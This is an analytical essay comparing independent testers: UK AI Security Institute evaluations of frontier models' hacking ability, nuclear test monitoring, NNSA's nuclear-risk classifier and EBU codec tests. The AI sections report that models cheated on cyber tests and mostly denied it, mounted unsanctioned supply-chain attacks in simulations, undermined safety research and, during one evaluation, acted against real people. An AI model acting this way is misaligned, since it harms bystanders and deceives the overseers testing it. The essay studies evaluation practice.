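- The solver is the procedure that turns the input into the model's answer. The simplest solver sends the input and collects the reply. Others add instructions, make the model criticise its first attempt, or run it as an agent that types commands into an isolated computer.
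- The scorer compares the answer with the target by matching text, running a program or asking a second model to mark it.

To measure a model's hacking ability, a tester could write 50 samples, each with the address of a vulnerable machine as the input and a secret string hidden on that machine as the target. The solver lets the model issue up to 100 commands, and the scorer checks whether the final answer contains the string. The tester can rerun the task on another model by changing one setting, or replace only the solver to see how much of the score comes from elicitation. Inspect records each exchange, so a person can later check whether the model solved the task or found a way round it.

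Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. They think it could become the industry's standard tool if the British government keeps funding it. Inspect gives small evaluators lasting access, which free credits from a developer do not, because nobody can take back software that anyone may copy and alter. But a fault in a shared component could distort results in several countries at once, and comparing the results would not reveal it.

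### Testing models as hackers

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers the Anthropic model announced on 7 April 2026. One of the two kinds of task was capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level attempts. No model had solved an expert-level task before April 2025. The testers averaged results over five runs, each with a budget of up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

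Puzzles test one skill at a time, so the institute also built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated network for models to attack. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole company network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

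Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with an underlying success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the average number of steps is the better measure. The testers stopped each run at 100 million tokens while performance was still rising, so the result understates what a patient attacker could do. But the range had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, which made the attack easier than a real one. The institute acknowledged both limitations and said that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another.

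The AI Security Institute's next range, a network called Zero Energy, came out on 1 December. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also solved the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and its computing cost at an estimated $50. It also reports that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

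Twelve successes in twelve attempts would normally put the true success rate above about 74%, but the head start makes that figure hard to apply to a correctly built range. The error does not change the overall trend. Mythos Preview, announced in April, finished The Last Ones in under a third of its attempts and never finished another range, Cooling Tower. By December, a newer model was finishing the institute's hardest range on every attempt. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

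### What the institute publishes

The Mythos Preview report names the model, compares it with its rivals and lists the test's weaknesses. It does not indicate whether Anthropic had to approve the text. A developer might also not mind this result, since security firms have reason to buy a model that is good at hacking.

The institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra are better evidence of its freedom to publish. After several incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems during tests, the institute checked before GPT-6 Astra's release whether the model would do the same when asked only to complete a cyber evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole environment, so that no command reaches a real computer. They turned off the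 filters that would normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt.

In simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model inventing identities and slipping malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The institute published a finding unfavourable to OpenAI, but it did so on 28 September, more than three weeks after the company released the model.

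The institute has also reported that all five frontier models in one set of cyber tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating limits what any tester can learn. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that publishing more information is no longer an adequate remedy once a model can recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. So far, the institute has responded by reading the transcripts and reporting what it finds.

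Other findings reach the public only through the developer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that the system card includes the institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but a developer chooses which findings to include in its own documents and what commentary to add. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also mention dozens of vulnerabilities that the institute found before models came out. The details of those vulnerabilities should mostly stay private, at least until the company has fixed them.

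In August 2026 the institute reported that, during one of its own cyber evaluations, agents with internet access had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that let it resume most testing around the start of October. An independent tester of dangerous abilities can cause the harm it is looking for, and nobody outside the institute was responsible for inspecting its precautions beforehand.

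### Tests with other governments

The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes the results. The two institutes still work together, and jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

A wider group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published three joint testing exercises. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity. Singapore and Britain led the third, which tested agents in July 2025, and the United States did not take part.

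Adan and colleagues went through the published reports and recorded what each of the ten members had done. They looked for who designed the tasks and scoring, who ran the models and who analysed the answers. In every exercise the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. In the language exercise, for example, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide for the human annotators and led the analysis. The reports on the second and third exercises describe these roles for some of the other members:

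| Member | Recorded contribution | Recorded as running models |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Independent tests | Yes, in both exercises |
| France, South Korea, EU AI Office | Tests, or variations on them, of agents | Yes, in the third |
| Canada | Translation and annotation, analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, part of the cybersecurity analysis | No |
| Kenya | Kiswahili annotation and analysis, then new tasks for agents | No |

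Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff marked the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. In the third, they built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, as did only one other member outside the leads. But the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Four members outside the leads contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, and Kenya was the only one of them with no recorded model runs.

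In the third exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had the least control over the scoring. India was not a member, and Kenya had no say in how the judges worked. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the errors, but a Kiswahili speaker with access to the scoring software would have been well placed to catch those in Kiswahili.

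### What small countries can do

These records show that a small institute in a lower-middle-income country can write test material that richer partners want to use. They are much weaker evidence of whether it could run the tests. Canada has no recorded model runs either, and a shortage of money or computers is not a plausible reason. Kenya and Canada may have agreed to do the language work because the others could not do it.

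Adan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of working from documents. The reports may omit things that happened, and the leading institutes probably described their own work more fully than their partners'. The pilot report identifies only the leaders' roles, and most contracts for access are secret. Three researchers coded each case separately and then discussed it until they agreed, which is careful but does not measure how often they disagreed at first. Adan and colleagues plan to conduct interviews, which would settle the question of choice much faster than more reports would.

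Only two of the twelve African evaluation projects in their study reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, tested speech recognition with about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation grant. A South African team studying sentiment in African languages used its university's hardware, some rented computing and volunteers, with no outside funding. Both teams spent little, but they worked on modest systems. None of the twelve projects had access to a model before its release or could see inside a proprietary one, so their results came after the decisions they might have influenced.

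The exercises also differ from metrology institutes' comparisons, in which each laboratory does its own measuring. When only the leader runs the models, the exercise cannot show whether another institute would have got the same score. Australia's separate tests come closest to checking this. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the exercise to lead. That would require little of the leaders, and the whole network would learn how reproducible its results are.

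### Criticisms and replies

Cavanaugh and Camilleri admire the institute but regard its reliance on early access as its main weakness. They want it to do more work that no developer can stop, such as helping British testing firms meet agreed standards and researching verification. The institute has not asked for compulsory powers. It said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after news broke that access had resumed.

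There are good arguments for a voluntary system. Companies give the institute early models with the safeguards off, and they might cooperate more slowly and grudgingly if the law required it. A British law could make testing a condition of sale in Britain, but it would hardly have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale there. The risk of a voluntary system is that the institute goes easy on developers to keep its access. The report on GPT-6 Astra is evidence that it does not always do so, but the public could not tell if it had softened other reports or never written them.

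Critics also have reason to ask about the staff's ties to AI companies. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of alumni from those companies. The government pays less than the companies do, so staff have a financial reason to return to them. The best argument for hiring from the companies is that NIST approved a suspect random number generator in 2006 partly because it had nobody qualified to judge it. Such hiring prevents that mistake but risks what James Kwak called cultural capture. The institute has published embarrassing results about OpenAI, but the staff's past jobs could still influence which dangers it looks for, and outsiders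 cannot easily check that.

Ministers have more direct control over which dangers the institute studies. In 2025 they removed whole subjects from its work without needing an act of Parliament, and they could do so again or close it. Leung is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gives the testers access to the top of government and ties their work to its policy. In the government's press release for the institute's first report on AI trends, Leung stressed "the importance of independent evaluation". The institute does not depend on AI companies for funding, but it has no such protection from the government. It has so far survived a change of governing party.

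## National laboratories in nuclear test monitoring and in AI testing

Two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, design the country's nuclear weapons, and a third, Sandia, engineers most of the non-nuclear parts. From the late 1950s they also helped build the instruments that detect other countries' nuclear tests. Since 2024 the agency that oversees them, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has tested whether AI models reveal weapons secrets. Few people outside government know enough to do either job. But both jobs involve a potential conflict of interest, because a ban on nuclear tests would have ended experiments the laboratories relied on, and the laboratories now use AI from companies whose models NNSA tests.

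### Detecting an underground bomb

In September 1957 the United States set off a 1.7-kiloton bomb (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT) called Rainier under the Nevada desert. Nothing radioactive escaped, so other countries could detect such a test only by the tremor it caused. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe how the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons laboratories, announced that instruments had picked up Rainier no more than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the distance to about 2,300 miles.

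A monitor also has to tell explosions from earthquakes, which are far more common. An explosion pushes the ground outwards on all sides, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards, whereas an earthquake first moves the ground up at some stations and down at others.

When Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in 1958, Harold Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, calculated that this method would need about 650 stations to identify 90% of events as small as a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviet delegation indicated that it would refuse, and the conference instead backed a British design with 160 to 170 land stations, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Whether a ban looked feasible therefore depended heavily on how small an explosion the network was expected to identify.

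So did the formula for estimating an explosion's size. Monitors start from the magnitude m, a logarithmic measure of the tremor, and calculate the yield Y in kilotons. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The yield at that magnitude depends on the formula:

| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American, about 1959: m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | about 19 kilotons |
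| Nevada, from later tests: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, from later tests: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | about 2.5 kilotons |

The early formula made seismometers look almost eight times less sensitive to Soviet tests than they were. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. Romney had useful data from very few explosions, so his estimate may have been an honest mistake, but it helped the opponents of a test ban.

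### The laboratories and the ban

Edward Teller, Livermore's best-known physicist, was among the fiercest of those opponents. He compared monitors to police chasing bootleggers and said the bootleggers had the advantage. In January 1963 he told a group of Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium.

Later that year the Senate considered a limited treaty that would ban tests everywhere except underground. Teller and John Foster, Livermore's director, urged senators to reject even that, mainly for military reasons. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it on condition that the government continued a vigorous programme of underground tests. The senators needed these men's expertise, but the men's laboratories would have lost much of their work if testing had stopped.

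The best technical argument against a full ban was decoupling, the possibility that a country could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a huge cavity, which weakens the tremor. In 1959 Albert Latter, also of RAND, calculated a reduction of up to 300-fold. A government panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner thought tenfold more likely. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the largest reduction on record is 70-fold, in a salt dome, and that a 2012 National Academies review expected 20- to 40-fold in harder rock. Cheating was therefore possible but harder than Latter had suggested. By 1965 the US government had spent more than the $3.2 million it had set aside for its own decoupled test but had not started work on the cavity.

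According to the National Academies, opponents of a ban in Congress and the executive branch seized on such findings as conclusive proof that a ban could not be verified. But the findings also led the government to pay for better monitoring. Academic seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year. Berkner's panel proposed about $18 million a year for improvements, and the government provided the money through Project Vela. Los Alamos and Sandia built detectors for Vela's satellites, the first two of which went into orbit in October 1963. According to DARPA's *Vela*, the satellites were meant to detect the light and radio signals of nuclear explosions.

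The project also paid for about 125 seismic stations around the world with standard instruments. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had asked for in 1963. University earthquake researchers used the same records, so the government no longer had a monopoly on the evidence.

### Accusations against the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the accusation to two errors.

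Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a Soviet test caused a larger tremor than a Nevada test of the same yield. In 1977 scientific advisers to the Air Force's monitoring centre accepted that its estimates needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. As a result, legal Soviet tests could still look illegal.

The second error concerned probability. Officials described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring that low, and an equal chance of measuring above 600, so a country planning to cheat could not count on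 the error being in its favor.

Monitors could also have reduced the uncertainty by combining measurements of different types of seismic wave. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√n). With K = 2, two methods give a factor of 1.6 and three give 1.5.

The Reagan administration instead pressed for CORRTEX, a Los Alamos technique that measures the shock wave with a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. It cannot be used to monitor secret tests, because the monitors have to know the place and time in advance. In a joint experiment in 1988, CORRTEX reportedly measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The Soviet news agency reported that distant seismometers had measured it at 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

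Van der Vink and Paine blame an "inherent conflict of interest", because the institutions that judged whether the treaties were verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. Both writers had interests too. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and van der Vink for IRIS, a university consortium, and both organizations ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But other people could check their main technical claims.

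### How outsiders checked the claims

In 1986 the NRDC agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site. IRIS began building a larger network in 1988. That year Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would do about as well as CORRTEX. Administration witnesses called the office's study flawed but gave no evidence, even when the House foreign affairs committee asked for it.

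The government also refused to release the yields of several Soviet tests, which outsiders could have used to calibrate their instruments. In 1989 a Soviet journal published a list of yields from other tests. A seismic station in Norway had recorded usable signals from four of these explosions, and the yields estimated from those signals were all within 30% of the published ones, the accuracy that officials claimed for CORRTEX. Four explosions is a small sample, but the outsiders had obtained it without the laboratories' permission. In 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote that past evidence had suggested some breaches.

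### The International Monitoring System

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has 187 signatories but is not in force, because nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the treaty's International Monitoring System. Its complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. These are the figures for the end of 2025 from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026):

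| Sensors | What they pick up | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | Waves through the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Seismic, auxiliary | The same, as a supplement | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

The member states fund the system and all sit on the commission that sets its policy, so no single government can dismiss the organisation's head by letter, as an American commerce secretary could in 1953. A large contributor can still harm the organisation by not paying. In 2007 the United States, which paid nearly a quarter of the $100 million budget, owed $38 million and lost its vote. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the organisation had warned it could not finish the network without the money. The members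 have frozen the budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, although many stations have ageing equipment.

North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, had an estimated yield of under one kiloton, and only about 60% of the monitoring network was working. Even so, 22 stations detected it, including one in South America. CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* records that member states received an automatic analysis in under two hours and a detailed one two days later. Analysts narrowed the location to less than 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty allows for an inspection.

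Seismic waves could show that an explosion had occurred but not that it was nuclear. Two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 km away, detected extra xenon-133, a radioactive gas. Scientists traced the wind backwards and found that the gas could have come from North Korea. They also examined releases from a Canadian nuclear laboratory, the main man-made source of the gas at Yellowknife.

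Such proof is not always available. North Korea's 2009 test registered at 61 stations, but none found radioactive traces. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test*, the country contained over 99.9% of the radioactive material.

The CTBTO sends the raw data and its analyses to all members, who make "their own judgments", and does not accuse anyone itself. Findings are hard to suppress because governments that distrust each other hold copies of the same records. A tremor that crosses borders also reaches instruments that the CTBTO does not control. But a country without trained analysts gains little from the data, so the organisation helps members set up national data centres.

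The system also limits exaggeration. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station behind the claim as PS23 in Kazakhstan, which belongs to the shared network. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said they were far below the 500 tonnes at which it can identify a nuclear test and that it could not determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found one signal that either an explosion or an earthquake could have produced, and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

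Another US official gave the magnitude as 2.75. That corresponds to a yield of about 5 tonnes under the formula for the main Soviet test site. If a cavity in hard rock had weakened the signal 20 to 40 times, the real yield would be 100 to 200 tonnes. These estimates are rough because the formula comes from much larger explosions at another site. They show that the accusation is physically possible, but not that it is true.

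The United States again had an interest in making the accusation, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the country would resume testing. China called the claim a pretext. This time, however, an outside institute published its own assessment within two weeks. The US government has since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise decoupled tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

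### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Its staff spent a year red teaming them (trying to draw out dangerous answers) in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish conversations about building a weapon from those about nuclear power, medicine or policy, keeping its classification level low enough to share it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

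NNSA and Anthropic could not test the classifier on real examples, because NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect users' privacy. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from examples that NNSA supplied. NNSA then checked the classifier's labels for them. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

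Every mistake was a missed weapons prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts that were mislabeled must be the same prompts as the 5.2% of weapons prompts that were missed. About 73% of the prompts therefore concerned weapons, and a set of 300 would have contained only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%. In real use, almost all conversations are harmless. If ten in a million concerned weapons, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations along with those ten.

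The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic, flagging questions about nuclear weapons that people had asked because of news from the Middle East. A further step, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic has given no detection rate for real conversations.

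### Why outsiders cannot repeat the tests

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapon design information is secret in the United States unless the government declassifies it. If a tester asks a model how to solve a particular design problem, only someone who knows the real solution can tell whether the answer is dangerous or nonsense, and even marking it "correct" could reveal a secret. A university or METR could test a model on published physics but could not tell how close an answer came to a working weapon.

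This limits what even the developers can learn. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 documentation for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that NNSA gives it only high-level results and guidance, which the company does not publish. OpenAI wrote the same year that its own unclassified tests could not settle the question and that a definitive assessment would need the government's involvement.

The secrecy is justified, but it removes the kind of check that worked in the 1980s. Seismologists could put their own instruments in the ground, whereas outsiders cannot repeat NNSA's tests without both the model and the secrets. The Federation of American Scientists warns against accepting AI systems' outputs on "institutional faith", and the same caution applies to secret verdicts about those systems. As with the government's secret hacking benchmark, the testers could still publish their procedure, including the number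 of questions and the pass mark.

Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but no company has to adopt it. The Energy Department, NNSA's parent, also belongs to the task force of the Commerce Department's testing centre. Its membership gives government nuclear experts a way to get access to models from the other companies that have signed agreements with the centre.

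### Customers as judges

The laboratories are also customers of AI companies. While NNSA was testing Claude for nuclear risks, it was looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). In July 2025 Livermore opened Claude to about 10,000 staff. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to run a model on a Los Alamos supercomputer for all three weapons laboratories. In December 2025 the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, for the Genesis Mission, its programme to speed up research with AI. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that it had used AI to develop faster and more cheaply than usual.

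As a customer, NNSA would have good reason to look for flaws in any model it put on a classified network, because a leak would harm NNSA first. The laboratories also get most of their budgets from Congress, not from AI companies, and they have less at stake in any one model than they had in nuclear testing.

The danger is greater once scientists depend on a model and their department has publicly committed its programme to AI, because a bad result would disrupt the laboratories' own work and embarrass their superiors. In the test-ban dispute, the known errors lay mostly in how demanding a standard officials set, which correction they chose and how they described uncertainty to Congress, and much less in the measurements. Bias could enter AI testing in similar ways if a laboratory asked too few hard questions, set a lenient pass mark or presented a good score on 300 artificial prompts as proof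 of safety.

Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's warhead work, so NNSA could ask one laboratory to repeat the other's AI tests. That would catch mistakes, but both laboratories answer to the same energy secretary, who also runs the Genesis Mission. Scientists with security clearances who reported to Congress would be more independent. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed seismic monitoring for Congress in 1988, but Congress closed the office in 1995.

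## Broadcasters' tests of audio codecs and television systems

Public broadcasters became testers because they bought equipment on a large scale. They chose between rival manufacturers' microphones, studio machines and transmission systems, and a bad choice of transmission system could leave millions of households with the wrong receivers. The BBC therefore employed its own research engineers, who were based at Kingswood Warren in Surrey from 1948. Smaller broadcasters shared the work through the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of mostly public broadcasters founded in 1950.

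Around 2000, the EBU's members needed advice on codecs, programs that compress sound or pictures for transmission and restore them at the other end. Kozamernik, Sunna and colleagues complained in the EBU's technical journal in January 2005 that manufacturers often claimed without evidence that their codecs were better than everyone else's. Other organisations' studies might have a commercial bias, so the members decided to run regular tests themselves.

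### How listeners rate a codec

A compact disc uses about 1,400 kilobits of data for each second of stereo sound, while an internet station in 2003 might have had 48. Codecs save data by discarding sounds that the ear is unlikely to notice, such as a faint tone next to a loud one. At very low bitrates, they also have to discard sounds that people do notice. The result may be dull, warbling or smeared, and listeners have to decide which fault bothers them least.

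Existing listening tests were designed for other purposes, either to detect tiny flaws in nearly perfect sound or to judge telephone speech. The EBU's audio group tried the telephone methods on broadcast material and found that none combined an absolute scale, a comparison with the original and precise results from a reasonable number of listeners. In 1999 it worked with a group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, on a new method called MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor".

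ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of coding systems* (2003) sets out the procedure. A listener can switch instantly between the labelled original of a clip, up to about 20 seconds long, and several unlabelled versions of it. Most of the unlabelled versions have been through the codecs under test, but one is the original again and another, the anchor, is the original with everything above 3.5 kHz removed, which sounds like a telephone. A test of eight codecs therefore has 11 signals, including the labelled original. The listener scores each unlabelled version from 0 ("bad") to 100 ("excellent").

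The side-by-side presentation makes the test sensitive. If listeners compared each codec only with the original, two mediocre codecs would both sound far worse than the original, and listeners could miss the difference between them.

The two disguised signals show whether the listener is paying attention. If a panel gives the hidden original 98 on average and the anchor 18, someone who scores them 70 and 55 either cannot hear the difference or is not trying, and the organisers can remove that person's scores. The anchor also shows roughly how the codecs compare with a familiar level of quality, although the ITU warns against using it to convert scores from one test to another.

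For listening tests, the ITU recommends experienced listeners and compulsory training, and says that 20 listeners are often enough under well-controlled conditions. Strictly, the results apply only to similar listeners, because ordinary listeners might tolerate faults that trained listeners find unacceptable.

### The internet codec tests

The EBU (2000) sent the ITU its first report on internet audio codecs in January 2000. The tests included MP3 at five bitrates from 16 to 64 kilobits per second. Listeners rated it "poor" at the lowest rates and "good" at the highest (Vercellesi, Zerbini and Vitali, *Objective and Subjective Evaluation MPEG Layer III Perceived Quality*). The EBU tested the same MP3 codec again in 2003 alongside newer ones. Quality generally rose with the bitrate, but with the older codecs it fell noticeably from 16 kilobits in mono to 20 in stereo, because the few extra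 kilobits had to carry a second channel.

*MPEG-4 HE-AAC v2* (Meltzer and Moser, 2006) reports the 2003 results of an EBU test of stereo audio at 48 kilobits per second. aacPlus, also known as HE-AAC, came first and mp3PRO second. Plain AAC and RealAudio 8 followed, with Windows Media Audio 8, the older RealAudio G2 and MP3 further down. Meltzer and Moser worked for Coding Technologies, the company that sold aacPlus, but the EBU ran the test and published the results.

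The top two codecs both used a technique called spectral band replication. High-frequency sound takes a lot of data to encode, but it tends to resemble the sound at lower frequencies. At 48 kilobits per second, aacPlus encodes only the sound below 8.3 kHz in the usual way. The receiver copies part of it upwards to fill the range up to 16.9 kHz, guided by one to three kilobits per second of instructions per channel. Two different codecs with this technique outperformed all the others, which is good evidence that the technique was responsible.

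The EBU's video group developed a similar method, SAMVIQ, and tested four internet video codecs in 2002 and 2003. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK and France Telecom each recruited 15 to 20 viewers. RealVideo 9 scored highest at every bitrate. At the larger picture size, it needed 550 kilobits per second to score 50, or "fair", compared with 650 for Windows Media 9, 1,100 for Envivio's MPEG-4 codec and more than 1,400 for Apple's QuickTime 6.

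Some new versions did worse than the ones they replaced. These are France Telecom's scores for two generations of Microsoft's codec, again at the larger picture size:

| Kilobits per second | 250 | 500 | 700 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Media 8 | 52 | 55 | 62 | 73 |
| Windows Media 9 | 50 | 43 | 50 | 70 |

The 12-point drops at the middle bitrates are large, but version 8 was not among the four codecs in the second round. Viewers therefore probably judged the two versions against different rivals, which can shift scores in a side-by-side test. However, the second round reused the first round's clips, so manufacturers could tune their codecs to them, and several newer versions still scored lower. In later EBU tests of surround sound, Kozamernik, Marston and colleagues (2007) also found that some codecs had got worse with development, and that some material still needed at least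 448 kilobits per second.

It is hard to say how much the rankings influenced what broadcasters and companies adopted. Meltzer and Moser list satellite radio in the United States, mobile television in Korea and the international standard for digital short-wave radio among the systems that used their codec's core components, but other bodies' tests had also favoured the codec. The influence of the test method, MUSHRA, is clearer. France Telecom's *Listening laboratory report (Audio codec Selection)* (2004) shows that the company used it in its share of the tests to select audio codecs for mobile phones, and the ITU (2015) has since revised the recommendation.

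### How the EBU checked its own results

The EBU's next big campaign, on surround sound, is the fullest example of these safeguards. It covered 19 combinations of codec and bitrate in the first round and 13 in the second (EBU, 2007). At least two laboratories tested each combination, so a fault in one listening room would show up as a disagreement between their results. The governments' joint AI tests mostly lacked this check.

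The engineers also measured the compressed files and found that Windows Media often used more data than its label stated. On one clip of salsa music, the version labeled 192 kilobits per second used 212.5, or 11% more. A tester who trusted the label would have credited Microsoft with quality that came from the extra data.

In other respects the EBU depended on the manufacturers, who chose the encoder settings. Some also supplied special versions. Microsoft's newest codec was a trial copy "for EBU" and Dolby's was a prototype. As with NIST's face recognition tests, buyers had to check that the product on sale was the version the EBU had tested.

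Coding Technologies found a serious bug in its codec after the submission deadline, when the EBU had already revealed the test clips. The EBU withdrew the codec and let the company enter a corrected version in a second round, which was supposed to use new clips. This was a sensible compromise, but two of the ten clips came from the first round, one of them from that round's training set, so the company could have practised on both.

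The EBU removed listeners who scored the hidden original 20 points below the panel's average or the anchor 20 points above it. It also removed anyone whose ranking of the codecs correlated too weakly with the panel's overall ranking. The first two rules catch careless listeners, but the third can also remove careful ones who dislike different faults from the majority, which makes the panel look more unanimous than it was. The rules removed 16 of 103 listeners in the first round and 16 of 87 in the second, including seven of the nine at one laboratory. AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation* notes that several of the nine listeners in a 2001 test would also fail today's screening rules.

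The EBU was too cautious about declaring differences between codecs, because it treated two codecs as equal whenever their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. If two independent averages have the same standard error, s, their intervals stop overlapping only when the averages are about 3.9s apart, but a difference of about 2.8s is already significant at the 5% level. Some of the codecs the EBU treated as equal therefore probably differed in quality.

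### Choosing American high-definition television

Much more money depended on the American tests of high-definition television, because the United States had to choose one system for the whole country, while the EBU's members could each pick a different codec. In 1987 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, set up an advisory committee led by its former chairman Richard Wiley. Broadcasters had asked for an inquiry partly because they feared that the FCC would give unused television channels to two-way radio users.

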